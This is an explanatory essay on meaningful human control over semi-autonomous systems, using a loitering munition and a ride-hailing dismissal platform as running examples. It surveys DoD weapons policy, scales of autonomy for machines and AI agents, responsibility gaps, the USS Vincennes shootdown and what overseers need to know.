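# Meaningful human control over semi-autonomous AI systems in workplaces and weapons

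## What semi-autonomous systems are and why control over them must be meaningful

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out some steps of a task without human input while people keep other steps, such as choosing the goal or approving the final act. One everyday example is a car that steers itself while a driver watches the road. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that people have enough control over such a system to prevent wrongful acts and to keep someone responsible for what happens. Campaigners and diplomats first debated this demand in relation to weapons, but the same problem arises wherever software proposes a decision and a person approves it, including decisions to hire and dismiss workers. People who accept the demand disagree about what it requires.

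### Dividing a task into steps

Two imagined cases show how people and machines can split the work. One is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A commander sends it out for two hours to search a stretch of land for enemy air-defence radars. When its sensor picks up a signal of the right type, it dives on the source. The other is a ride-hailing platform whose software scores drivers for signs of fraud and flags some for dismissal. A clerk clicks to confirm each flag, and the software then closes the driver's account.

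| Step | Loitering munition | Dismissal platform |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Commander | Managers |
| Search for cases | Munition | Software |
| Pick out one radar or one driver | Munition | Software |
| Decide to act on it | Munition, by a rule fixed before launch | Clerk |
| Act | Munition | Software |
| Stop or undo | Crew, if a radio link allows it, and only before impact | Staff with power to reopen the account |

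Both systems are semi-autonomous in the broad sense because people still carry out some of the steps. The important difference, shown in the fourth row, is that somebody at least clicks on every driver, while nobody looks at the particular radar before the munition destroys it.

People commonly describe such arrangements by the human's role. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can veto, and "out of the loop" if no person takes part once the system has started. The clerk is in the loop. The munition's crew is on the loop if a data link lets them call off a dive, and out of it otherwise.

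The phrase "human in the loop" is handy but imprecise. Its meaning depends on what counts as an action. If a commander approved a munition's launch, the munition could be described as having a human in the loop for the mission but not for the strike. The phrase also doesn't indicate how much the person knows. It never appears in American weapons policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published while the Pentagon was preparing to revise its 2012 rules.

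The Department of Defense's revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous systems are operator-supervised, which means they select targets themselves but are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 version of the directive used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

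A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A "fire and forget" homing missile can therefore count as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back after launch. For the missile to qualify, the directive requires the crew to use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker, when it switches on, will find only the target they chose. The operator of a semi-autonomous missile may have less power to stop an attack than the operator of a supervised autonomous gun, because the classes are based on who chose the target, which is only one part of control.

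The same loitering munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive, depending on its intended use. The glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class or type of target. A munition that its crew sends to destroy one radar battery, at a position they have identified, can therefore count as semi-autonomous. If they send it to attack any radar of a given type that it finds in the area, it is autonomous, although people still chose the area, the hours and the type.

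These definitions may change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 requiring the Pentagon to update the directive. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the memorandum allows 90 days for the work, and also complains that people routinely confuse the classes. On 23 September, after the 90 days had passed, Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still described the existing review procedure as the one in force.

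### Where the phrase comes from

In April 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal controls over weapons, published *Killer Robots*, a critique of UK government policy on autonomous arms. The paper called for a positive duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit it with the first use of the phrase. By May 2014 the phrase had become a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person only presses a button when a computer instructs them to, which Article 36 (2015) said in a later briefing was not enough.

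Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) for the delegates who met in Geneva in April 2016. They start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. If both premises are right, putting a person somewhere in the process is necessary but not enough, and the remaining question is what that person must know and be able to do.

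A person can rely on a machine's signal and still have meaningful control, though the second premise could be read as denying this. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile after launch. They still count this as meaningful control. Roff and Moyes need not disagree, because they object to acting without awareness, and a trained pilot can know what the radar picture means, how far to trust it and what the missile will do. The clerk at the ride-hailing platform might have far more time than the pilot and still lack meaningful control if the screen shows only a name, a risk score and a button.

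Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" served mainly as a marker for something that states still had to define together. Horowitz and Scharre warned that an undefined phrase could become a pleasant slogan, or could appear to resolve a problem that it had only renamed. Roff and Moyes listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability. Horowitz and Scharre wanted operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to be sure that the act is lawful, using properly designed and tested weapons that they have been trained on. The two lists overlap heavily on what the operator must know, but Roff and Moyes made the capacity for timely intervention a separate element, while Horowitz and Scharre treated it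 as part of design, testing and training, which more easily accommodates missiles that cannot be recalled after launch.

### Why people want control, and what kind

People disagree about what meaningful human control requires partly because they disagree about what it is for. Four reasons for wanting human control recur in the debate, and they do not all support the same form of control.

The simplest reason for human control is that people catch mistakes. A clerk might notice that a driver's suspicious detours all fell on a day when floods had closed the main road. On this reasoning, control is valuable only as far as it improves accuracy. If most of the decisions that reviewers overrule were right, the same reasoning favors removing reviewers from individual decisions and putting the effort into testing. Horowitz and Scharre add that a failing autonomous weapon could engage a large number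 of wrong targets. The remedy for that is the power to halt the whole system, which differs from a duty to approve each act.

Control must also be meaningful so that attacks are lawful. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A sensor that recognises radar signals does not detect families sheltering next to the transmitter. A person has to make these legal judgements, though perhaps not at the moment of the strike. A commander who knows that the search area is empty desert and limits the flight to two hours may have made them before launch. People disagree about whether this is enough. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see meaningful control as a way of designing and using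 weapons to comply with existing law from "maximalists", who see it as a separate requirement. Maximalists would consider a weapon illegal if it failed this requirement, even if it could comply with all existing law.

Responsibility, a further reason for control, requires an identifiable person who knew enough and had enough authority to answer for the result. That person need not have reviewed the individual case, so the manager who set the fraud threshold could fill the role better than the clerk. Of the reasons for control, this is the easiest for an organisation to satisfy on paper, by recording somebody's name against each decision.

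Another argument for human control appeals to the dignity of the person affected. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), objects that autonomous weapons would hold a power over life and death previously reserved for humans. Peter Asaro, a philosopher whom Horowitz and Scharre cite, derives the need for human control from rights to dignity that he finds in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. On this view, a person who stands to lose a life or a livelihood is owed another person's consideration, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes. That requires attention to the individual at the time of the decision, which a commander cannot give by approving a two-hour search. The argument is stronger for the driver, who is plainly an individual under judgement, than for the munition,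 whose target is a piece of equipment, though the crew beside it may die.

Suppose tests showed that the platform's software was wrong about one driver in a hundred, and that the software and clerk together were wrong about three in a hundred. Someone who cares only about error should remove the clerk. Someone who cares about dignity should keep a human decision and give the clerk time to hear the driver's side. Someone worried about responsibility may accept either arrangement as long as a manager is accountable for it. Measuring accuracy further would not resolve their disagreement, because they want control for different reasons.

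### The responsibility gap

The worry about responsibility goes beyond poor record-keeping. People ordinarily hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person could have known what would happen and had some control over it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets those conditions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias popularised the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. The maker of an ordinary device answers for its design and the user for its use, but a machine that changes its own behaviour through experience can act in ways that neither could predict. He argued that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that its usual practices of blame cannot cover.

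In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, and they did not make its later choices. The commander ordered the mission but did not pick the target, so it seems unfair to blame the commander for that killing. The machine cannot be blamed because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow held that waging war justly requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

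Horowitz and Scharre describe a narrower "accountability gap", which opens when a weapon that normally behaves lawfully malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. They also give the natural reply to the broader argument, that machines are not moral agents and a person who uses an autonomous weapon as a tool to commit a war crime is the one who committed it. The same reasoning extends to recklessness, a familiar ground for blame, as when a commander launches a munition over a town knowing that it sometimes mistakes a civilian transmitter for a military one. It does not cover errors that nobody could have foreseen, but older weapons produce those too, as when a shell with a hidden flaw falls short. The gap argument is therefore strongest if learning systems make unforeseeable errors much more common, and much weaker if testing can turn those errors into known risks that somebody chose to take.

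Semi-autonomous systems can raise the same difficulty even when they do not learn. If the platform gives its clerk twenty seconds per driver and no access to the trip records, the clerk must decide without the knowledge or time to decide well. Blaming the clerk would be unfair. Yet this need not be a true gap, because the managers who set the quota and withheld the records knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Some philosophers base their whole account of control on links of this kind. They require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

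The more common approach grades the position of the overseer, whoever has the job of controlling the system, by three criteria. Initiative is who proposes, decides on and starts an action, the person or the system. Understanding is what the overseer knows about the system, the situation and the likely effects of acting. Intervention capacity is whether the overseer has the means, time and authority to stop, change or reverse an action.

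## Initiative, or who decides on an action and starts it

Initiative has four parts: setting the goal, proposing ways to reach it, choosing among the proposals, and starting the act. A person can keep some of these and leave the rest to the system. The ride-hailing clerk chooses and starts the dismissal with one click, while the commander only launches the munition.

People nearly always set the goal, so disputes about autonomy are mostly about the other three parts.

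### Levels of autonomy

Engineers, arms-control campaigners and AI researchers have all drawn up "levels of autonomy", most of which are scales of initiative. The most influential came out of research on remotely operated undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked ten ways for an operator to share this work with a computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.

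From level 7 upwards, the computer chooses and starts actions without asking the person, so the levels differ only in how much it tells the person about them. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of scholars, adapted this kind of scale to weapons. *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) and his later guidelines for diplomats sort control over an attack into five levels, from a person who deliberates on every target to a weapon that needs no human involvement after launch. The two scales correspond closely, and both running examples can be placed on each.

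| Who chooses and who starts | Sheridan and Verplank | Sharkey | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does both, unaided | 1 | 1 | |
| The machine offers options and a person picks | 2–4 | 2 | |
| The machine picks and a person must approve | 5 | 3 | Dismissal platform |
| The machine acts unless a person vetoes | 6 | 4 | Munition with a radio link |
| The machine acts with no person involved | 7–10 | 5 | Munition without a link |

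Sharkey's single bottom level makes sense for weapons, because a report sent after the explosion can't protect people who were standing beside the radar.

Giving each system a single level of automation can obscure differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, and grades the automation of each function separately. On this model, the munition and the dismissal platform get similar grades for everything except deciding. Unlike "level 5", the separate grades also show that the clerk's decision rests entirely on an analysis done by software.

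### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a multi-step task. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the role that the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that this role can vary while everything else stays fixed, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, receiving the same request five times from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

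When the user is an operator, the agent does nothing without approval. It suggests search terms when the user opens a browser and summarises a report when the user clicks a button. When the user is a collaborator, they receive a draft plan, edit it, divide up the work and can take over the agent's share at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent "takes initiative" in planning and doing the work. The user comments on the plan and the references and can pause the agent, but may not be able to edit its output directly.

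An approver sees the plan, but the agent doesn't request comments on it. The agent contacts the approver only when it needs a password, gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and its abilities don't dictate the choice. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one do simple sums unsupervised. If that's right, a company can't defend removing people from a decision just by pointing out how good its software has become.

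They propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and setting. To find an agent's level, testers would let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually add human help until it reached a passing score. This test seems to measure an agent's skill as well as its design. An agent that never asks for help but fails without it would be rated less autonomous than a more capable agent built the same way.

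The five roles have spread quickly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts them and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents them alongside a 2023 scale by Morris and others that names the AI's role instead of the user's. Both scales include a "consultant", but Morris and others use the word for an AI that waits until a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent calls on.

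### How much involvement workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked American workers how far people should take part in tasks that AI agents might do. Their Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction from the others, and a higher number means more human involvement. At H1 the agent does the whole task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input to do its best work. At H3 person and agent are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

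The Stanford team took its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It kept only tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025 it recruited workers through LinkedIn and two online platforms, Prolific and Upwork. Participants first talked about their jobs in a recorded interview, then rated only the tasks they confirmed they knew. After the team dropped occupations with fewer than ten participants, it had 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and ratings for 844 tasks. Another 52 people, who research or build AI agents, rated the same tasks for how much human involvement the technology then required.

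Equal partnership was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations, and H5 was the most common only among editors. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower one on about a quarter. The experts rated 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, as mostly H1. Workers were still open to some automation, and for 46.1% of the tasks their average answer leaned towards letting an AI do the whole task if it could.

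These figures are weaker evidence about control than they appear. The survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who answered "moderate" may have expected the AI to make mistakes, and might answer differently about a better AI without changing their mind about who should be in charge. The expert ratings describe the agents of early 2025, so they are out of date, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

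Collaboration also isn't quite the same as initiative, because equal partners still have to settle who makes the final choice. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), a later study that gave the scale to both workers and developers, interprets it in a way closer to initiative: the agent leads the task at H1 and H2, and the human leads it at H4 and H5. But both studies asked people about tasks they do themselves. A driver may be happy for software to plan every route and still want a person to decide whether to close the driver's account.

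### The argument that a person must start each grave act

We can't determine from these scales how much initiative people ought to keep. One answer is that a person must choose and start the gravest acts every time. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, come close to this position on weapons in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). Their argument draws partly on Robert Sparrow and has three premises and a conclusion.

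1. Some acts, such as killing a person, are so grave that a moral agent must decide on them, meaning someone who can grasp what the victim stands to lose and can answer for taking it.
2. A machine is not a moral agent.
3. When a machine selects a target and begins the attack, the people who launched it decided only to launch it, and nobody decided on that attack.
4. Therefore a person must choose and start every such act.

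Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect. Even in war, he argues, soldiers must acknowledge the enemy as persons, and they can't do so if nobody decides whether the target lives or dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini add two more reasons to involve a human. A human can act as a fail-safe against strange errors of machine perception, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich, and a court can hold a human criminally responsible. But a supervisor with a veto could catch such errors, and a commander who knew of the risk could stand trial. Only respect for the victim seems to require that a human make a decision about that particular victim.

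Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, rejects the appeal to respect. She says that a lion hunting its prey isn't being inconsiderate, and neither is a robot that attacks an enemy combatant because it was programmed to. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces a decision about a life to a check that the target is legitimate. A simpler reply is that nobody sends the lion, but people build and launch the robot, so any disrespect is theirs. This reply defends the first premise but somewhat weakens the third, because it treats the launch as a decision to attack.

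The argument therefore depends mostly on whether "the act" means the whole mission or a single strike. The same ambiguity makes "human in the loop" imprecise. Roff and Moyes listed "control over what?" among the questions states still had to negotiate.

Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, proposes a test for whether an early order controls a later outcome. A commander has control if some order would bring about the outcome in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome wouldn't occur without that order. By this test, a commander can control a strike that happens two hours after the launch order. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that on a crowded battlefield, commanders often can't tell whether the situation will stay similar enough to the one they had in mind.

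### A person who approves every item on a list

The clerk at the ride-hailing platform meets the requirement in the conclusion, since no driver loses an account until a person chooses and starts the dismissal. But if the clerk confirms every flag without reading it, the drivers are no better off than with the software alone. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn money unaided poses much the same risks as one that needs only a single quick approval from a user, though a safety framework might treat the first as more dangerous.

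The problem remains when the person gets several options to choose from. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, warns that people may simply accept the top item on a ranked list of targets unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require Sharkey's level 1 or 2 for every weapon. They would allow level 3, mere approval, only as an exception agreed by states, such as for attacks on people in places like deserts or the high seas, where no civilians are present. Sharkey's warning is a problem for this rule, because an operator who always takes the first suggestion at level 2 is only approving it.

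The person doesn't also have to propose the action. The police propose a search, but the magistrate who signs the warrant still makes the decision if he or she read the grounds and was prepared to refuse. The clerk sees only a name and a score, with no grounds to read, and so lacks knowledge that a larger share of the initiative wouldn't provide.

Control over the proposals does matter in another way, because it determines which cases the clerk sees. Suppose the software flags mostly drivers who work at night. Even if the clerk judged every flagged case fairly, the night drivers would still bear nearly all the suspicion, because the clerk would never see the daytime drivers the software passed over.

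### A gun that fires by itself

Some defensive weapons are possible counterexamples to the argument. Phalanx, a gun on US Navy ships, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. A person only turns it on and sets the limits within which it may fire. Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS protect places on land from rockets and shells in a similar way. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that states have not challenged the autonomy of these systems in international talks.

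Shooting down a shell has no victim, so a defender of the argument can say it isn't a grave act. That defence fails if an aircraft with a crew strays into the gun's sector, and the gun may have to fire before anyone has identified the aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept Sharkey's level 4, supervision with a veto, for weapons that defend only against objects. Their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), described the exception more loosely, as the defence of sites and vehicles with people in them. They also concede that as weapons get faster, the veto may give only an illusion of control.

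A better defence of the gun is that, if its limits are narrow enough, the person who set them has arguably already decided what it will shoot at. Amoroso and Tamburrini call relying on such limits alone "boxed autonomy". They think it falls short of meaningful human control unless the space and time are so restricted that people can reliably trace each choice of target back to an operator.

- An operator fires a salvo of homing missiles at one particular line of enemy tanks. The missiles coordinate so that two don't hit the same tank, which means that each in a sense picks its own target. Amoroso and Tamburrini still count this as the highest level of human control, because the order already covered every tank.
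- In one of its modes the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has marked out. It can't loiter, so the operator must be convinced that there are valid targets in the box before firing. They call this a borderline case and lean against allowing it. An early version of the missile worked only in this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had to seek an urgent modification that let a person select the target by laser.
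- The Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition, can search an area for radars for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy crew could move a mobile radar next to a school.

The munition in the running example flies for two hours, longer than the Brimstone but not as long as the Harpy. Its commander's claim to have decided on each strike at launch would be much harder to believe if the munition were flying at the edge of a town than over empty desert.

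The third premise is therefore false for the tank salvo and plausible for the Harpy. A more defensible conclusion would be that a person must either start each grave act or set limits so tight that their order already determines it. People who care most about respect for the victim may find this too weak, because nobody considered the tank crews individually. But artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, so anyone who rejects the tank salvo for that reason must also reject much of ordinary warfare.

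### Whether automation and human control can rise together

The scales of autonomy also assume that any initiative a machine gains is control that a person loses. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls this thinking "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He puts automation on one axis and human control on another, and argues that a good design can score high on both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, while its user frames the picture, decides when to take it and can touch the screen to move the focus.

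Pumps that give patients painkillers show that automation and human control can vary separately. A drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that chooses doses from sensor readings has more automation, but the patient still has no say, and the sensors can't assess how much pain the patient feels. A third pump lets patients squeeze a trigger for more, but locks for six to ten minutes between doses and caps the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to adjust the dose, explains the limits to the patient and has a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps at once.

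He describes failures from both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the pilots' manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent. One such lock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) qualifies the view, saying that designers should often pursue high automation and high control together, depending on the context.

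Shneiderman's optimism doesn't extend to defensive weapons. He groups them with airbags and pacemakers as devices with high automation and low human control, because no one has time to step in. He wants such devices to be designed and tested extremely carefully, and cites the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, as an example of excessive autonomy.

In each of Shneiderman's successful examples, people set limits in advance and the machine keeps to them, which restricts how far his argument reaches. The pump has a lockout, and a lift opens its doors only at a floor. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which applies his two axes to meaningful human control, accepts high autonomy only within "clearly defined human boundaries". It gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react. The traders would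 still have authority over the algorithms but couldn't use it in time. People can let a machine propose, choose and start actions and still remain in control if the goal and the limits already settle what matters. When nobody can foresee which cases will come up, letting the machine take those steps also means letting it make the decision.

The limits also have to be based on the facts that matter to the decision. The ride-hailing company could set its software to close an account only when the fraud score passes 95 out of 100, and the software would apply that limit every time. But the limit wouldn't protect a driver who made suspicious-looking detours because of a flood, since the score doesn't take account of the flood.

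Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of both control and autonomy, so a company's claim to have achieved high levels of both is hard to check. In his examples, the person in control is also the person the machine serves. The patient squeezes the trigger because he is in pain, and the passenger presses the button because she wants to reach the fifth floor. The managers of the ride-hailing platform could have excellent control over their software in this sense, with clear displays and settings they can adjust at will, while the driver has none.

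## Understanding, or what the person in control must know

The ride-hailing clerk has the initiative but not the knowledge to use it well. To judge a flag properly, the clerk would need to understand the system (what the fraud software measures and where it tends to go wrong), the situation (what this driver did and what was happening on the roads that day) and the likely effects of acting (what will happen to the driver if the account closes now).

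A person can know one of these without the others. The engineer who wrote the software may never have heard of the flood that closed the main road, while another driver would remember the flood but not know that the score ignores it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a framework for the military use of AI, lists ignorance of the system and lack of situational awareness as separate ways for control to fail. Training can correct ignorance of the system, but only information from the scene can correct a lack of situational awareness.

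The overseer needs to know what effects a decision will have, because they determine how sure the overseer has to be. Someone closing an account that can be reopened the next morning can act on weaker evidence than someone launching a warhead. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to anticipate harm to civilians.

### Situation awareness

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) gives the standard account of what it means to understand a changing situation. It divides understanding into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

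Suppose the crew of the loitering munition have a video link and can call off a dive. They perceive a radar antenna and two buses parked beside it. They comprehend the scene if they realise that the building behind the buses is a school and that the buses are waiting for children. They project correctly if they work out that the children will be outside when the munition arrives in three minutes. A crew could see every object on the screen and still fail at comprehension or projection.

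Without a video link, the commander must rely almost entirely on projection, judging before launch what might be beside any radar in the area over the next two hours.

Endsley treats attention and working memory as the main limits on situation awareness, since people can take in and combine only so much information at once. Experienced people work around these limits by matching what they see to a kind of situation they already know. This is fast and usually works, but if they pick the wrong kind of situation, they may interpret everything that follows to fit it.

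### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All of the roughly 290 people on board died. The ship carried Aegis, the most advanced radar and anti-aircraft missile system of its day. Aegis tracked the airliner, but people decided what kind of aircraft it was, judged it hostile and turned the firing key.

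The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airport, and American intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. When the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, the Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, adds that the ship had entered Iranian waters against standing orders after gunboats fired towards its helicopter.

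The first serious mistake concerned the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with an identifying code. One type of code was used only by military aircraft, while another could be used by any aircraft. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on his console soon after take-off. The code reader did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, and he left it reading codes from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the airliner was an F-14. Another sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

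The airliner climbed steadily throughout. The captain received correct altitudes until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer responsible for relaying aircraft information began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the console directly in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew were reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large display he was using couldn't show altitude in real time. He fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat, and the missiles struck the airliner at 13,500 feet.

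Accounts differ on where the "descending" report came from. The investigators compared recordings from the ship's computers with the crew's testimony and found that the radar data had been accurate. On advice from a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what they already expect. They also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range. Cox blames a change in the number the computers assigned to the airliner. In his account, the captain asked about the old number, which by then belonged to an American jet descending towards its carrier, and the answer he got was correct for that jet. The investigators had looked for a mix-up between tracks on the ships' shared data link and found none. If Cox is right, the captain misunderstood the system because he didn't know the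 number had been reassigned, whereas the investigators' account implies that the crew misread a correct display.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and hadn't answered repeated warnings. Crowe's doubt was reasonable, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked.

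But Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly decided that the aircraft was an airliner, because he saw that it was climbing and giving off none of the radar signals of an F-14. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had. The investigators thought that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis.

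A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because a human approved the shot. The people who relayed the radar information to the captain made it less accurate. A simple change to the equipment might have improved understanding, and Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### How much to know about the system

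An overseer can know how reliable a system is, how it works, or why it produced a particular output. These kinds of knowledge serve different purposes, and control does not necessarily require all three.

Suppose the fraud software is right about 95% of the drivers it flags, and the clerk knows only this figure. Of every 1,000 flagged drivers, 950 committed fraud and 50 didn't. If the clerk approves every flag, 50 innocent drivers lose their accounts. If the clerk tries to correct for this by rejecting 50 flags at random, only two or three of them, on average, will belong to innocent drivers. About 47 innocent drivers will still lose their accounts and about 47 fraudsters will keep theirs, so the total number of mistakes nearly doubles.

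The clerk's only sensible options are therefore to approve every flag or reject every flag. Let *B* be the benefit of removing a fraudster and *C* the harm of dismissing an innocent driver. Approving a flag does more good than harm on average only if 0.95*B* is greater than 0.05*C*, or *C* is less than 19 times *B*. This calculation is useful, but managers could do it once, before buying the software, so it doesn't give the clerk anything to do.

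To improve on the software in individual cases, the clerk needs information that separates wrong flags from right ones. One kind is how reliable the software is under different conditions. Suppose a munition identifies radars correctly in 99% of tests over desert but only 59% of tests over towns. If nine tenths of the tests took place over desert, the average would be 95%. A commander who knew only that average would badly overestimate the munition's reliability over a town.

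Another kind of knowledge comes from evidence outside the software. With the trip records open, the clerk could recognise the flood-day detours without knowing anything about how the score works.

Knowing how a system works matters mainly because it shows where the system will fail. The clerk needs to know that the fraud score leaves out road closures, but doesn't need the formula behind it, just as a fighter pilot doesn't need to understand the circuits in a radar set. The sailor on the Vincennes who reported an F-14 needed to remember that his code reader stayed where he had pointed it.

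The reason for an output is useful if the overseer can check it. Given "Three detours of more than five kilometres on 12 March", the clerk knows which date to look up, whereas "Unusual trip pattern" only makes the score sound better founded. Reasons can also matter when the output is correct. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a user study of decision-support software, mentions the hope that explanations will help people notice when an AI would decide for discriminatory reasons. If the platform's software picked out drivers by nationality, the clerk would have grounds to object even if every flagged driver was guilty.

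To control individual decisions, a person must know where the system fails and have some independent way to check the case at hand. They don't need to understand fully how the system works, but an overall accuracy figure is not enough.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

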